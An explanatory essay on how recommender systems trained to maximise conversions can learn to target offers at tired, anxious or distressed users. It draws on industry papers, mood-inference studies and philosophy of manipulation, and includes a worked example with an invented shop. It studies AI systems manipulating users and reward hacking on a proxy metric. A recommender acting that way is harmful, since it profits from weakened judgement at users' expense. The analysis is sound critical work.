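# How optimising for conversion can teach a recommender to exploit users' emotional states without being told to

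## What a conversion-optimised recommender learns from, and how it infers mood and fatigue

A recommender system is software that chooses which products, videos or advertisements each visitor to a website or app sees, in what order, and sometimes with what wording or at what price. Shops, social networks, streaming services and betting sites all run such systems, and many tune them for conversions, which are the actions a business wants from a visitor, such as a purchase, a deposit or a subscription. Engineers train the system on records of what people did before, and this training, rather than a set of handwritten rules, determines which offer goes to which person.

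That last fact raises a concern. If people accept certain offers more readily when they are tired, anxious or low, and the records contain some trace of those states, then a system trained only to raise conversions may learn to make those offers at those moments, even though nobody asked for it.

### One visit

*Designing for the Next Click* (Rath, Stiegler and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that arranges the rows of recommended products on the product pages of Target, the American retailer. When a shopper follows a search result to a sofa, the system first assembles a list of numbers, called features. Some describe the sofa's category, relative price and brand group, and whether it is new, trending or on sale. Others record whether the shopper has recently viewed, bought or added to the cart this product or others in its category. No feature on the list concerns the time of day or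 the shopper's mood.

The system then scores eighteen candidate rows ("Users also Viewed" is one) and displays the best seven. The rule that turns features into a choice is the policy. For each displayed row, the system records a 1 if the shopper clicks on it and a 0 otherwise. This number is the reward, which the learning algorithm is built to maximise. The system retrains every day on recent visits, so the policy changes slightly from one day to the next. In a live test of almost two weeks, the learned arrangement raised clicks on the website by 4.9% and orders by 2.8% compared with a fixed one.

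Target's reward was clicks, and orders rose along with them. But a reward can also diverge from the business goal. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (2026) describes a deployed system for choosing push messages whose reward was a same-day signal. Users who showed that signal tended to convert, but across messages the correlation between the signal and conversion was about −0.8, so the reward tended to favour the messages that converted worst. A learner optimises the reward it receives, and the daily update does not correct for anything the reward omits.

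The policy can control much more than the order of a page. *RIE-Greedy* (Li, Casanova and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes staff of the marketing-software company Braze, lists frequency, timing, offer, text and creative design as what a marketer must decide for each promotional email. Its data come from a real 2025 campaign that pressed customers to extend service contracts. They cover about 200,000 decisions, with 113 features of each customer's history and behaviour and 50 possible combinations of discounts, free months and credit. The reward was 1 if the customer extended within three days, which about 0.3% did. A customer who later regretted extending still counted as a 1.

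### Ranking, experimenting and planning ahead

The commonest design predicts conversions and ranks by the prediction. At Meta, as Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MARCO*, explain, the score for an advertisement is a product of two estimates:

$$P(\text{conversion} \mid \text{shown}, x) = P(\text{click} \mid \text{shown}, x) \times P(\text{conversion} \mid \text{click}, x)$$

Here $x$ stands for the features at the moment of display. An advertisement with a 2% chance of a click and a 5% chance of a sale after the click gets a score of 0.1%, which is used in the auction for the space. Shen and colleagues say this decomposition has been the industry standard "for over a decade".

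A ranker of this kind learns only from what the system happened to show. A contextual bandit adds deliberate experiment. It sees the features, picks one action, observes the immediate reward and improves its choices. Target uses a version called LinUCB, which gives each option $a$ the score

$$x^\top \hat\theta_a + \alpha \sqrt{x^\top A_a^{-1} x}$$

The first term is the estimated reward, a weighted sum of the features with a separate set of weights $\hat\theta_a$ for each option. The second term is large when the system has little experience of that option with visitors like this one ($A_a$ accumulates the experience), which makes the system more likely to try unfamiliar options. The constant $\alpha$ sets how strongly it favours them. In practice, the distinction between rankers and bandits is not sharp. In simulations that Li, Casanova and colleagues built from the email data, a system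 that chose the offer it rated highest and retrained regularly did about as well as systems with explicit exploration, because chance in the training process already varied its choices.

Neither design looks past the present response. A long-horizon learner does. It uses reinforcement learning to maximise a sum over many interactions,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0$ only the next response matters. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away still counts for about a third of its face value. An action that earns nothing now can therefore win if it leaves the user in a condition where later rewards come more easily.

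Businesses use all of these designs today, but most advertising relies on prediction and ranking. Meta (2025) credited a new model of this type, continuously refreshed and trained to predict outcomes such as clicks or conversions, with 5% more advertising conversions on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025. Target and the push-message system use bandits. Rankers are also spreading to choices that were previously not automated. *Dynamic Click Destinations* (2026) describes a large advertising platform that predicts, for each click, whether a person is more likely to convert on the advertiser's website or in its app, and sends them to that destination.

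Long-horizon learning is rarer. *RecoMind* (Ben Ayed, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Pinterest, says that its deployment at web scale "remains scarce", since the system must explore hundreds of millions of items and the engineering is costly. In a live test on a video platform, the paper's own system increased the number of videos that people watched for more than ten seconds by 15.81%. A company can also pursue a long-term goal without reinforcement learning. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) aims to increase return visits to Pinterest by predicting which items people will save and come back to, and ranking those higher.

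Commercial examples are scarce, and the clearest one had platform revenue as its stated aim. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a long-horizon learner that ran on the live-streaming feed of Kwai, an app of the Chinese video company Kuaishou, from July to October 2024, with over 20 million users in the treatment group. The learner received a reward when a viewer clicked, watched, followed a streamer or sent a virtual gift. Revenue rose by 38.64%, with a wide confidence interval of 13% to 60%, while the number of people sending gifts each week rose by only 5.37%. If gifts account for the revenue, the average giver spent roughly 30% more. The experiment did not establish who those givers were or how they felt about it afterwards.

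### How emotional state enters

Engineers can explicitly include mood as an input to a recommender. Software scores a user's stress or sadness from voice recordings, messages, facial expressions, heart rate or typing rhythm, and the recommender uses that score alongside its other features.

Information about mood can also enter a recommender without anyone labelling it. Many systems use the hour of the visit, the length of the session and the speed of scrolling as features. A betting site also has a record of how much a customer has lost since logging in. Each of these may vary with fatigue or distress. Newer models depend even less on people choosing the right features. Meta's *From User Sequences to Scaling Laws* (2026) describes advertising models that take in thousands of a user's past actions, with their order and timing, and learn which combinations predict a response. The paper does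 not mention mood, but the timing of those actions includes the hour and pace of use even if nobody turns them into separate features.

A recommender that detects passing states, such as anxiety over a bank statement, can treat the same person differently at 10 a.m. and 1 a.m. One that detects only lasting traits, such as an anxious temperament, will treat that person the same way every day. The distinction also matters when interpreting accuracy figures, because a model can score well by learning each person's usual mood without detecting any change in it.

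### How well the inference works

The highest accuracy figures come from short, controlled sessions, which are far from the task of recognising that someone is having a bad day. *Fusing Wearable Biosensors with Artificial Intelligence for Mental Health Monitoring* reviews one study that classified the stress of 32 people with up to 94% accuracy from heart signals and 100% from skin conductance, and another that reached 95–99% with 30 students doing Sudoku. Each participant supplied three stress labels over 45 minutes to two hours.

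Consumer devices do worse in the studies covered by a second review, *Examining the Use of Consumer Wearable Devices and Digital Tools*. In one study, a Garmin watch's stress score was associated with positive moods of high and moderate intensity but not with agitated negative moods, which is nearly the opposite of what a stress score should show. In another, heart rate alone tracked self-reported stress better than Garmin's score did.

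Phone data can reveal more about mood, within limits. *Detecting momentary reward and affect with real-time passive digital sensor data* used phone and watch data from 245 people with depression, who repeatedly reported how they felt. For people the models had not been trained on, predictions beat chance on 12 of the 15 questions, generally with at least two hours of data. A stricter test is whether predictions beat the person's own average, but researchers have often left out that comparison. *Comparing personalized and population-based models for predicting momentary negative affect* calls the evidence "sparse and mixed" and cites two earlier studies that omitted it, including one that reported a correlation of about 0.59 between predicted and reported mood from hour to hour. *Incremental Value of Smartphone Sensing for Monitoring Momentary Affect Intensity in Adults* did make the comparison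 and found that the average accounted for a substantial part of the performance. Phone data improved on it significantly only for negative feelings, which is a concern if systems respond to low moods.

Emotion is also hard to infer from voice. *MEDUSA* (2025) describes the system that won a 2025 challenge on emotion in natural speech, which named the right emotion 43% of the time. *Lessons Learnt* (2025) lists eight emotions in the challenge data, so guessing would be right about one time in eight. Part of the difficulty is that human raters supply the right answers, and a system can hardly be reliable about an emotion, such as fear, that the raters cannot agree on. For *Benchmarking Open-Source Speech Emotion Recognition in Naturalistic Mandarin Spine Clinic Consultations* (2026), raters listened to recordings of 65 patients and relatives. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is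 what chance would produce, they reached 0.76 for happiness, 0.32 for sadness and 0.08 for fear.

So a system can infer passing moods from everyday data, but only weakly, and much of its apparent success comes from knowing how the person usually feels. These studies drew on tens or hundreds of volunteers. A large platform may do better because it has far more people and far longer histories to learn from, but it seldom has users' own reports of how they felt, which makes the task harder.

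### A recommender with emotion among its inputs

*Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (Jain, Pitsko and colleagues, 2025) describes ESMR, a recommender designed to use emotion for the user's good. ESMR includes the user's emotional condition in its state, the set of features a long-horizon learner receives before it acts. The 1,000 users are simulated over 30 days, with a pool of 1,000 short videos.

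The researchers inferred emotions from behaviour, without measuring what users felt. A clustering algorithm sorted each user's days into groups with similar activity, and the researchers named each group. They called days with much scrolling but little watching "stressed", and days with bursts of likes and shares "excited". A neural network then learned to predict these labels from activity data with 98.3% accuracy. This is weak evidence that the network can detect emotions, because the labels came from the same activity data and the network could predict them by recovering the algorithm's sorting rule.

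On ordinary days ESMR ranks videos by the predicted chance that the user will watch. After three or more consecutive days of negative or neutral emotion, a reinforcement learner takes over, with the reward

$$R = R_{\text{eng}} + \alpha R_{\text{emo}} + \beta R_{\text{cause}}$$

The engagement term $R_{\text{eng}}$ grows with watch time and scrolling. The term $R_{\text{emo}}$ adds a fixed bonus when the user moves out of a negative emotion, and $R_{\text{cause}}$ rewards improvement in the activity features that a causal-discovery algorithm had linked to the next day's emotion. Jain and colleagues report that the average number of negative days fell from 5.22 to 2.14, while engagement fell by only 2.25%. The benefit is unproven even in simulation, because this result is hard to reconcile with their comparison of different rewards. In that comparison, users had 14.98 negative days with the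 full system and 15.45 without the emotion term, and recovery took slightly longer with the term.

The design is still instructive because its good intention is expressed only in the reward. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are set to zero, the learner still receives the emotion label and can still find out which videos keep a stressed user watching, but it is now rewarded only for keeping them watching. ESMR's ordinary-day ranker already works this way, with the predicted emotion among its inputs and whether the user watches as its only target. Jain and colleagues acknowledge the risk of unintended emotional manipulation and ask for consent, transparency and user controls in any deployment.

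A learner also does not need a label for the user's emotional state. A bandit like Target's could have the hour among its features and a "last chance" discount among its options. If people accept that discount unusually often after midnight, fitting raises the weight on late hours for that option, and the bandit shows the discount more often at night, even though the word "tired" appears nowhere in the data or the code. Removing a "stressed" column would change little if the data still included scrolling speed, which carries much the same information.

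This is also why the modest accuracy figures are less reassuring than they may seem. A classifier that is right 43% of the time would be a poor basis for a diagnosis, but a recommender only needs a feature that shifts, even slightly, the odds of one offer succeeding relative to another. *Dynamic Click Destinations* reports a gain of 0.42% in value to advertisers, on a system that handles over a billion eligible clicks a day. Whether tired or anxious people respond differently to offers is an empirical question. If they do, and if some recorded feature varies with their condition, a learner with enough data can exploit the correlation without any concept of emotion.

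## What it means for a system to exploit someone without intent

A bandit algorithm that has learned to show a "last chance" discount after midnight has a large weight on late hours but nothing resembling a motive. Whether it exploits anyone depends on what "exploit" means. In bandit theory, exploitation only means choosing the option with the best record so far, so every bandit does it. In the narrower moral sense, it means gaining from someone's weakness at their expense. Most of the relevant work is about the related idea of manipulation, and much of the disagreement is over whether manipulation requires intent.

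### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied manipulation by systems whose designers did not want it. They identified four properties that definitions of manipulation draw on and asked how one could establish each, but did not settle on a definition.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour raises its reward in training. To find incentives, an analyst draws a diagram of causes and effects and looks for a path from the system's action to its reward through the variable of interest. For a bandit rewarded for sales, there is a path through the shopper's decision but not through how tired the shopper will be tomorrow, because a bandit's training does not count tomorrow's reward, as a long-horizon learner's does. A system may still fail to act on an incentive, for instance because it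 has too little data to discover the behaviour.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" only for systems that reliably act on their incentives, and they state that the word implies nothing about minds or moral status. They judge intent from behaviour, which lets them separate a systematic pattern from an accident. A bandit displays intent in this sense if it shows loan adverts to a distressed customer week after week and adjusts when customers respond differently, but not if it shows such an advert once as an experiment.

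Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change what they do, believe or want. Researchers cannot determine this from the system's output alone, because it depends on what users know. They can ask users whether they are aware of the system's influence, but users may be wrong about how the system works, and the question itself may prompt them to say yes. Researchers can instead measure how well users understand the system, for example by testing whether they can predict what it will do.

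Judging whether a recommender harmed someone requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened, and the choice of comparison is often disputable. "No recommender" could mean a random order, the newest items first or a competitor's product. The choice is easier for a single purchase, because the offer can be compared with what the same shop would have shown if it had ignored the customer's condition.

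Carroll and colleagues see problems with both including intent in a definition of manipulation and leaving it out. A definition that includes intent relies on something nobody has agreed how to measure, while one that omits it could count a single unlucky experiment by the bandit as manipulation.

### Hidden influence and careless influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions intentionally and covertly, "by targeting and exploiting their decision-making vulnerabilities". These vulnerabilities include biases that most people share and circumstances particular to one person. One of the paper's examples is a bank that targets financially desperate people with high-interest loans. Influence is hidden if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware. The midnight shopper sees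 the discount but cannot see that it was chosen because of the hour, so it qualifies as hidden influence.

A recommender's exploitation of users is not intentional if nobody planned it. Susser and colleagues include the word "intentionally" in their general definition of manipulation, but they leave it out when they define online manipulation as the use of information technology to influence decisions covertly by exploiting vulnerabilities. That definition still requires someone to use the technology, presumably the company. It is unclear whether a company that only wanted more sales "uses" its recommender to exploit anyone.

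Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, denies that manipulation must be hidden. He imagines Zaire, an expert in targeted advertising, who sees more and more adverts for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly what the advertisers are doing, but still begins to doubt her plan not to have children. Klenk also objects that, on the hidden-influence view, influence stops being manipulation once the victim sees through it, which makes the wrong depend on the victim's alertness and favours educating the public over restraining companies. Awareness is also little protection against fatigue, since knowing that a betting site times its offers for when users are tired does not make anyone less tired.

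Klenk proposes that manipulation is careless influence. The manipulator wants someone to do something and picks a method without regard for whether it reveals any reasons the person may have for doing it. This definition still requires someone to have that aim. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, replaces the aim with a function. A subscription that is hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, even if no individual intended that. He also renames carelessness "indifference", because manipulators can plan with great care. YouTube's system for choosing the next video meets the revised definition, because it does not choose videos for the purpose of showing viewers reasons to watch.

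This account applies easily to a system without intentions, but it may be too broad. A reward based on sales does not measure whether a recommendation reveals reasons to the user, so any recommender trained on that reward alone is indifferent in Klenk's sense, including one that offers umbrellas when it rains. Klenk accepts that his view has this problem of breadth when applied to generative AI, and he does not treat manipulation as wrong by definition. Still, indifference alone cannot distinguish a recommender that exploits people from one that merely sells them things.

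### The objection from intention

The case against calling any of this manipulation runs as follows.

1. To manipulate someone, one must intend to influence them.
2. A recommender has no intentions. It computes scores and displays the options that score highest.
3. So a recommender cannot manipulate anyone.
4. If no engineer or manager intended the result either, nobody manipulated the customer.

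People who argue this way often go one step further and conclude that nothing wrong of this kind took place.

The first premise, that manipulation requires intention, has solid support. Several of the definitions surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) include the word "intentional" or "intentionally". Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024), a post by the philosophers who wrote the paper *Manipulative Machines*, gives an example that shows why. Daniel, three months sober, sees a stranger who looks like the former partner he used to drink with, and he feels an overwhelming desire to get drunk. The stranger has influenced him in a way that bypassed his reasoning, but has not manipulated him. Without some requirement like intention, anything that stirs an unreflective desire would count as a manipulator.

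### Intention as a matter of function

One reply rejects the second premise: a system intends an outcome if it would stop acting as it does once the action no longer served to bring that outcome about. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, make this exact. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, Bob would not bother with the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were doomed anyway, he would still light it, so he did not intend to destroy the car. In a simplified form, a system with policy $\pi$ intends an outcome $O$ if, for some alternative policy $\hat\pi$,

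$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] \le \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[U \mid O \text{ guaranteed to be as under } \pi\right]$$

where $U$ is the reward. In words, the alternative would do at least as well if the outcome came for free. A further condition excludes outcomes that contribute nothing to this result.

Suppose that 3% of midnight visitors buy when they see the discount and 2% buy when they see the ordinary page. With a reward of 1 per sale, the discount earns 0.03 per visitor and the ordinary page earns 0.02. If the extra sales were guaranteed on either page, the ordinary page would also earn 0.03 and the system would have no reason to prefer the discount, so it intends the sales. If the customers' later regret were guaranteed instead, the ordinary page would still earn 0.02 and the system would still prefer the discount, so it does not intend the regret. It also does not intend the customers' tiredness,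 which it cannot affect. Ward and colleagues make the same point about a user who falls asleep with a video app running, where the system collects its reward but did not intend the sleep.

This kind of intention shows up in behaviour. Ward and colleagues cite agents trained to collect a coin at the end of a video-game level. When experimenters placed the coin directly in front of one such agent, it kept running to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not its reason for running. An agent trained with coins in varied positions changed course. Similarly, one can check whether a recommender that retrains every day drops the midnight discount when the discount stops raising sales.

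A simpler functional definition, restated in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), gives a similar result. Under this definition, a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted differently, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will lead to it, and benefits from it. A bandit meets all four conditions for a sale, but not for regret, which it can't recognise because its data doesn't record it.

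The functional reply succeeds, but it shows only that the system intends to sell, which was not in dispute. Whether the system also intends to exploit weakness depends on how finely the analyst draws the diagram. If "accepts without thinking it over" appears as a separate step between the offer and the sale, the system intends that step too, because this definition counts the means to an intended end as intended. The behavioural test is also permissive, as Ward and colleagues acknowledge. A thermostat would pass it, since it stops heating a room that is already warm.

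The Cardiff philosophers use the idea of function differently, and their version is more helpful. They count a behaviour as manipulative if it tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making and this tendency partly explains why the behaviour exists. The effect of the stranger's face on Daniel does not explain why the face looks as it does. The bandit's weight on late hours, by contrast, is large because people who saw the discount late at night accepted it. If they accepted because they were too tired to think it over, their tiredness partly explains the weight.

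### The operator's part, and harm without a manipulator

Another reply is to consider the company instead of the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) lists several bases for attributing an intention to an AI system: its designer's intention, the product's purpose, its user's intention, or its foreseeable effects. The philosopher Marcia Baron, whom Carroll and colleagues cite, argues that manipulators need not be aware of any intent to manipulate, as long as they have an aim and are reckless about how they reach it. Farina (2026), drawing on Klenk, holds in *From knowing too little to knowing too much* that negligence can also be enough. Either description fits a company that optimises its system for sales and never checks how the system produces them.

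The case against the operator strengthens with time. On launch day, perhaps nobody could have known. After three months of refund requests piling up among midnight orders, a manager who has seen the figures and keeps the policy has chosen to keep it. That choice may or may not matter in court, since some laws depend on the purpose of a practice and others on its effect. But this argument is weakest where the mechanism is hardest to see, in a system with thousands of features whose weights change daily and which nobody has examined. It also establishes only who should answer for a policy, not whether the policy did anything wrong.

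The most useful reply here accepts all four steps and rejects only the conclusion that people draw from them. Someone who takes out a loan at a bad moment owes the same interest whether or not anyone meant to target them then. Some philosophers of manipulation hold a compatible view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. The complaint about a conversion-optimised recommender is that it profits from people's bad moments and leaves them worse off, which requires no claim about intention.

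### Three tests for an exploitative policy

An exploitative policy gains reward because a user's judgement is weakened, and it leaves the user worse off by their own later standard.

A system exploits a user's emotional state only if it would show the same person something different were their temporary state, or the traces of it in the data, different. A trace can be an explicit stress score or a proxy, such as the time of day. Both count as emotional-state variables, whatever the engineers called them. The dependence must also be part of the system's policy for choosing what to show, so a single experimental display does not count.

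The gain must come from weakened judgement. This is the hardest test, because a state such as fatigue changes what people need as well as how well they decide. Let $p_{\text{tired}}$ and $p_{\text{rested}}$ be the shares of people who accept an offer in each condition, and let $p^{*}$ be the share who would accept if they had a tired person's needs but a rested person's judgement. Then

$$p_{\text{tired}} - p_{\text{rested}} = \underbrace{(p_{\text{tired}} - p^{*})}_{\text{weakened judgement}} + \underbrace{(p^{*} - p_{\text{rested}})}_{\text{changed needs}}$$

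The discounted item might be a sofa, with 3% acceptance at midnight and 2% by day. If nobody needs a sofa more at midnight, $p^{*}$ is 2% and the entire difference comes from weakened judgement. For a taxi, acceptance might rise from 2% by day to 12% at midnight while $p^{*}$ is also 12%, because a clear-headed person who had to get home would order one too. A policy meets the test if it would stop favouring the offer in that state when the judgement term is set to zero. Any figure for $p^{*}$ is an estimate, because nobody is exhausted and clear-headed at once.

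A person can have "weakened judgement" without believing anything false. The encyclopedia describes a recent theory by Robert Noggle that manipulation works by inducing mistakes, including akratic choices, which go against the person's own better judgement. It also reports Michael Cholbi's suggestion that people whose resistance to temptation has worn down may form intentions that do not reflect their considered values. A shopper makes this sort of mistake if she knows she does not want a sofa but buys it because refusing takes more effort than she has left.

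Finally, the user must be worse off by their own later standard. The sign of this is regret, meaning that the user later judges they would not have accepted the offer in a normal state. (In bandit theory, "regret" has an unrelated meaning, the reward a learner missed.) Relying on the user's own standard means the analyst does not have to decide which purchases are good for people. Carroll and colleagues similarly suggest that platforms ask users, after a change has happened, whether they approve of it.

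Every product has some buyers who regret it, so the regrets that matter here are those of people who would not otherwise have bought. Of 10,000 midnight visitors, 300 buy the sofa, and 200 of them would have bought it anyway. If a tenth of rested buyers usually regret the purchase, we would expect about 20 of those 200 to regret it. If 90 of the 300 regret it, then about 70 of the 100 additional buyers do.

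Regret is an imperfect standard. People may grow used to a bad purchase, or never learn what it cost them. They may also regret a sensible decision that turned out badly, so the standard has to be whether they regret accepting the offer in that emotional state, given what they knew at the time.

The definition does not require influence to be hidden, for the reason Klenk gives. It also excludes influence that people end up glad of, so a policy that signs up exhausted people for a pension plan they later value is not exploitative in this sense. Susser and colleagues would still see a harm to autonomy if the influence was hidden.

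### Practices that resemble exploitation

Helpful personalisation can depend on a person's state as closely as exploitation does. Farina gives the example of someone who asks a friend to text them before each morning run as motivation. Similarly, a music app that plays something quiet late in the evening adapts to the user's changed needs, and the user is content the next day.

Open persuasion gives people reasons they can examine, so an advert that uses it should work at least as well on an alert reader as on a drowsy one. Open persuasion can also appeal to emotion. As the encyclopedia notes, graphic pictures of the damage smoking does are not obviously manipulative, even when viewers learn nothing new from them.

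Price discrimination means charging customers different prices according to what they will pay. A student discount depends on a lasting circumstance and does not rely on anyone's confusion. A fare that rises at midnight because people are desperate to get home is more troubling, and in ordinary speech many would call it exploitation. The definition deliberately excludes it because the company profits from need rather than from weakened judgement, but that does not make the fare fair. If riders pay the higher price only because they are too exhausted to compare it with a cheaper one, the fare does meet the judgement test.

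Dark patterns are interface designs that work against the user, such as a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. Designers usually craft them by hand and show them to everyone. The patterns may take advantage of weak judgement, cause plenty of regret and harm tired people most, but they don't single those people out. That changes if a learned policy decides who sees the pattern and when, and picks people when they are least attentive.

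### Four hard cases

Offering a taxi to a tired person at midnight is state-dependent but harmless, because fatigue makes the ride more useful and few passengers regret taking it. But suppose the app has learned to list its premium car first at that hour because tired riders do not scroll down to the ordinary one. Their need for a ride does not explain the extra revenue, and those who notice the fare the next morning may well regret their choice. The same app can therefore run a helpful policy and an exploitative one on the same screen.

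Offering comfort food to a sad person is harder to judge, because sadness can both change what someone wants and weaken their restraint. One customer enjoys ice cream after a bad day and doesn't regret it. Another is trying to stop binge eating, and the same offer arrives when they are least able to refuse it. If the reward counts orders, it is the same for both. The policy exploits the second customer but not the first, so how bad it is overall depends on how many customers resemble each. It is worse if the system learns to target people who order most when they are sad, since they are likely to include those with the most to regret.

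The loan after a gambling loss looks like the clearest case. The offer follows a recorded loss, and a person who has just lost money may borrow to win it back, which they would not do on a calmer day. But the need for cash may be real. If the loan covers rent that the bet was meant to pay, the borrower accepts partly out of need and may later stand by the decision. A gambler who borrows, bets again and wins may feel no regret, so asking whether they would want the same offer after their next loss is a better test than asking whether they are pleased with the outcome.

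A discount shown only to anxious people may help them or exploit them. If the reward counts only sales, discounting does not reduce it, so the learner would show the discount to calm people too if that beat the other options with them. The discount evidently works better on the anxious. Perhaps they are anxious because they are short of money, and a lower price meets a real need. Or perhaps the words "last chance" prey on their worry, and they buy something they did not want even at 20% off. One could separate the two by offering the same price without the deadline and seeing whether they still buy. The definition also covers only passing states, so a policy that responds to a lasting anxious temperament fails the state test, although the person may lose just as much.

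## How a learner told only to raise sales finds the tired customer

A shop can end up with an exploitative policy through a learner that looks no further than the visit in front of it. For a visitor with features $x$, the learner picks the offer with the highest estimated chance of a conversion:

$$a^*(x) = \arg\max_a \hat P(\text{conversion} \mid x, a)$$

Here $a$ stands for an offer, and the hat marks an estimate from past visits. The benefit to the visitor is a separate quantity. If $b(x,a)$ is what a purchase is worth on average to the person who makes it, by their own later reckoning, then the average benefit per visit is

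$$W = \mathbb{E}\left[P(\text{conversion} \mid x, a)\, b(x, a)\right]$$

The learner's formula does not include $b$. That does no harm as long as every purchase is worth about the same to its buyer, because more sales then mean more benefit. But if one offer sells well and serves its buyers badly, the formula does not penalise it.

Businesses have an ordinary reason to leave $b$ out, since they can count today's sales but few measure what a sale was worth to the buyer. This omission can lead to reward hacking, which *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) defines as occurring when the training reward greatly overestimates the true value of some action, so that a policy can score well on the reward but poorly on true value. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) raises this concern about commercial platforms, which may enlarge their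 share by driving overconsumption instead of increasing what users get. In the long-horizon setting of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), even a small reward for an intermediate goal can make the best-scoring policy stay at that goal and never go on to the final one.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who cares about several things, which limited resources force into trade-offs, and a machine whose objective includes only some of them. They prove that if the optimisation settles, everything the objective leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level. In their illustration, the designers of a content recommender care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, but reward only the first two. Overall value rises for a while and then falls. The theorem does not apply directly to a shop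 with a short list of ready-made offers, because the shop cannot trade away its customers' benefit so freely.

### An invented shop

The shop and numbers below are invented. The shop can sell the same product with a plain offer, which states a price, or a pressure offer, which adds a countdown clock and a subscription that renews automatically.

| | Plain offer | Pressure offer |
|---|---|---|
| Rested visitors who buy (75% of visits) | 6% | 4% |
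| Tired visitors who buy (25% of visits) | 5% | 9% |
| Worth of a purchase to the buyer | +£10 | −£8 |

Rested visitors notice the renewal clause, and some leave. Tired visitors need the product no more than rested ones do, but the countdown works on them because checking the terms takes effort. On these assumptions, the extra purchases they make under the pressure offer come from weakened judgement.

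A learner that cannot distinguish tired visits from rested ones has to compare each offer's average conversion rate. The plain offer converts $0.75 \times 6\% + 0.25 \times 5\% = 5.75\%$ of all visits, and the pressure offer converts $0.75 \times 4\% + 0.25 \times 9\% = 5.25\%$, so the learner shows everyone the plain offer. Every 1,000 visits then produce 57.5 purchases, worth £575 to the buyers.

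Now the shop adds a feature that marks tired visits. The plain offer still converts better for rested visitors, at 6% against 4%, but the pressure offer converts better for tired visitors, at 9% against 5%. The learner switches tired visitors to the pressure offer, and overall conversion rises to $0.75 \times 6\% + 0.25 \times 9\% = 6.75\%$. Per 1,000 visits, rested visitors make 45 purchases worth £450 to them, and tired visitors make 22.5 purchases worth −£180 to them. Buyers' total benefit falls from £575 to £270.

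The shop has gained ten sales per 1,000 visits, and each one has cost its customers £30.50 in lost benefit. The whole loss falls on the tired quarter. Showing everyone the pressure offer would have done more damage, bringing buyers' benefit down to −£420, but the learner avoids that policy only because rested people would buy less. Customers' benefit plays no part in its choice, and the damage is a side effect of the extra sales.

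### What one more feature changes

Writing $p(x,a)$ for the chance of a conversion, the gain in sales is an instance of a general inequality:

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}_x\left[p(x,a)\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_a p(x,a)\right]$$

The left side is the best result from making everybody the same offer, and the right side is the result from choosing the best offer for each kind of visitor. Once a learner has good estimates, adding a feature can never reduce the sales the learner can achieve. No such inequality holds for $W$. A company that keeps the features that raise conversions will therefore keep this one, whatever its effect on the buyers.

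The feature need not identify tired people accurately. Suppose a share $q$ of some group of visits comes from tired people. The plain offer converts $6 - q$ per cent of the group and the pressure offer $4 + 5q$ per cent, so the pressure offer converts more visits once $q$ exceeds one third. A quarter of all visits come from tired people, so any feature that picks out a group with a modestly higher share, above one third, is enough.

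Suppose a fifth of the shop's visits come late at night, and half of those are from tired people. Among all late-night visits, the pressure offer converts 6.5%, compared with 5.5% for the alternative. If the learner's only input is the hour, it shows the pressure offer to everyone who visits late, rested or not. Conversion over the whole shop rises only from 5.75% to 5.95%, but buyers' benefit falls from £575 to £361 per 1,000 visits. Using the hour alone produces a fifth of the sales gain that would come from knowing exactly who is tired, and about 70% of the harm.

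Leaving out the feature does not reliably protect buyers either. If 40% of visits came from tired people, as they might on a site that is busiest after midnight, the learner without the feature would give everyone the pressure offer, and buyers would lose £480 per 1,000 visits. Adding the feature would return the plain offer to rested visitors, and buyers would gain £72 instead. With a different set of offers, the same feature could also benefit buyers at the original shop. If a shorter, clearer page converted 9% of tired visitors into purchases worth £10 each, the learner would adopt that page too, and buyers' benefit would rise to £675.

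*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) proves a more general result of this kind. In its model, a platform repeatedly offers a user one of several products at a price it sets. Some low-quality products are "glossy", meaning that an attractive appearance or drawbacks that appear later hide their low quality for a time. The paper compares a platform that knows no more than the user with one that has learned from similar customers which products are glossy. The user does not know that the second platform has this information.

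This knowledge raises the platform's profits whether the gloss fades quickly or slowly, but the user gains only if it fades quickly. High-quality products are never glossy in the model, so a platform that knows which products lack gloss can also guide the user towards better ones. If the gloss fades slowly, steering the user towards glossy products becomes so profitable that the user ends up worse off than when the platform knew less. Offering more products then increases the user's loss. The journal version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (2025), reports the same three findings. Unlike the customer's fatigue, gloss is a property of the product, and this platform plans ahead while the shop's learner does not. But both comparisons keep the seller and the customer the same and add one piece of information.

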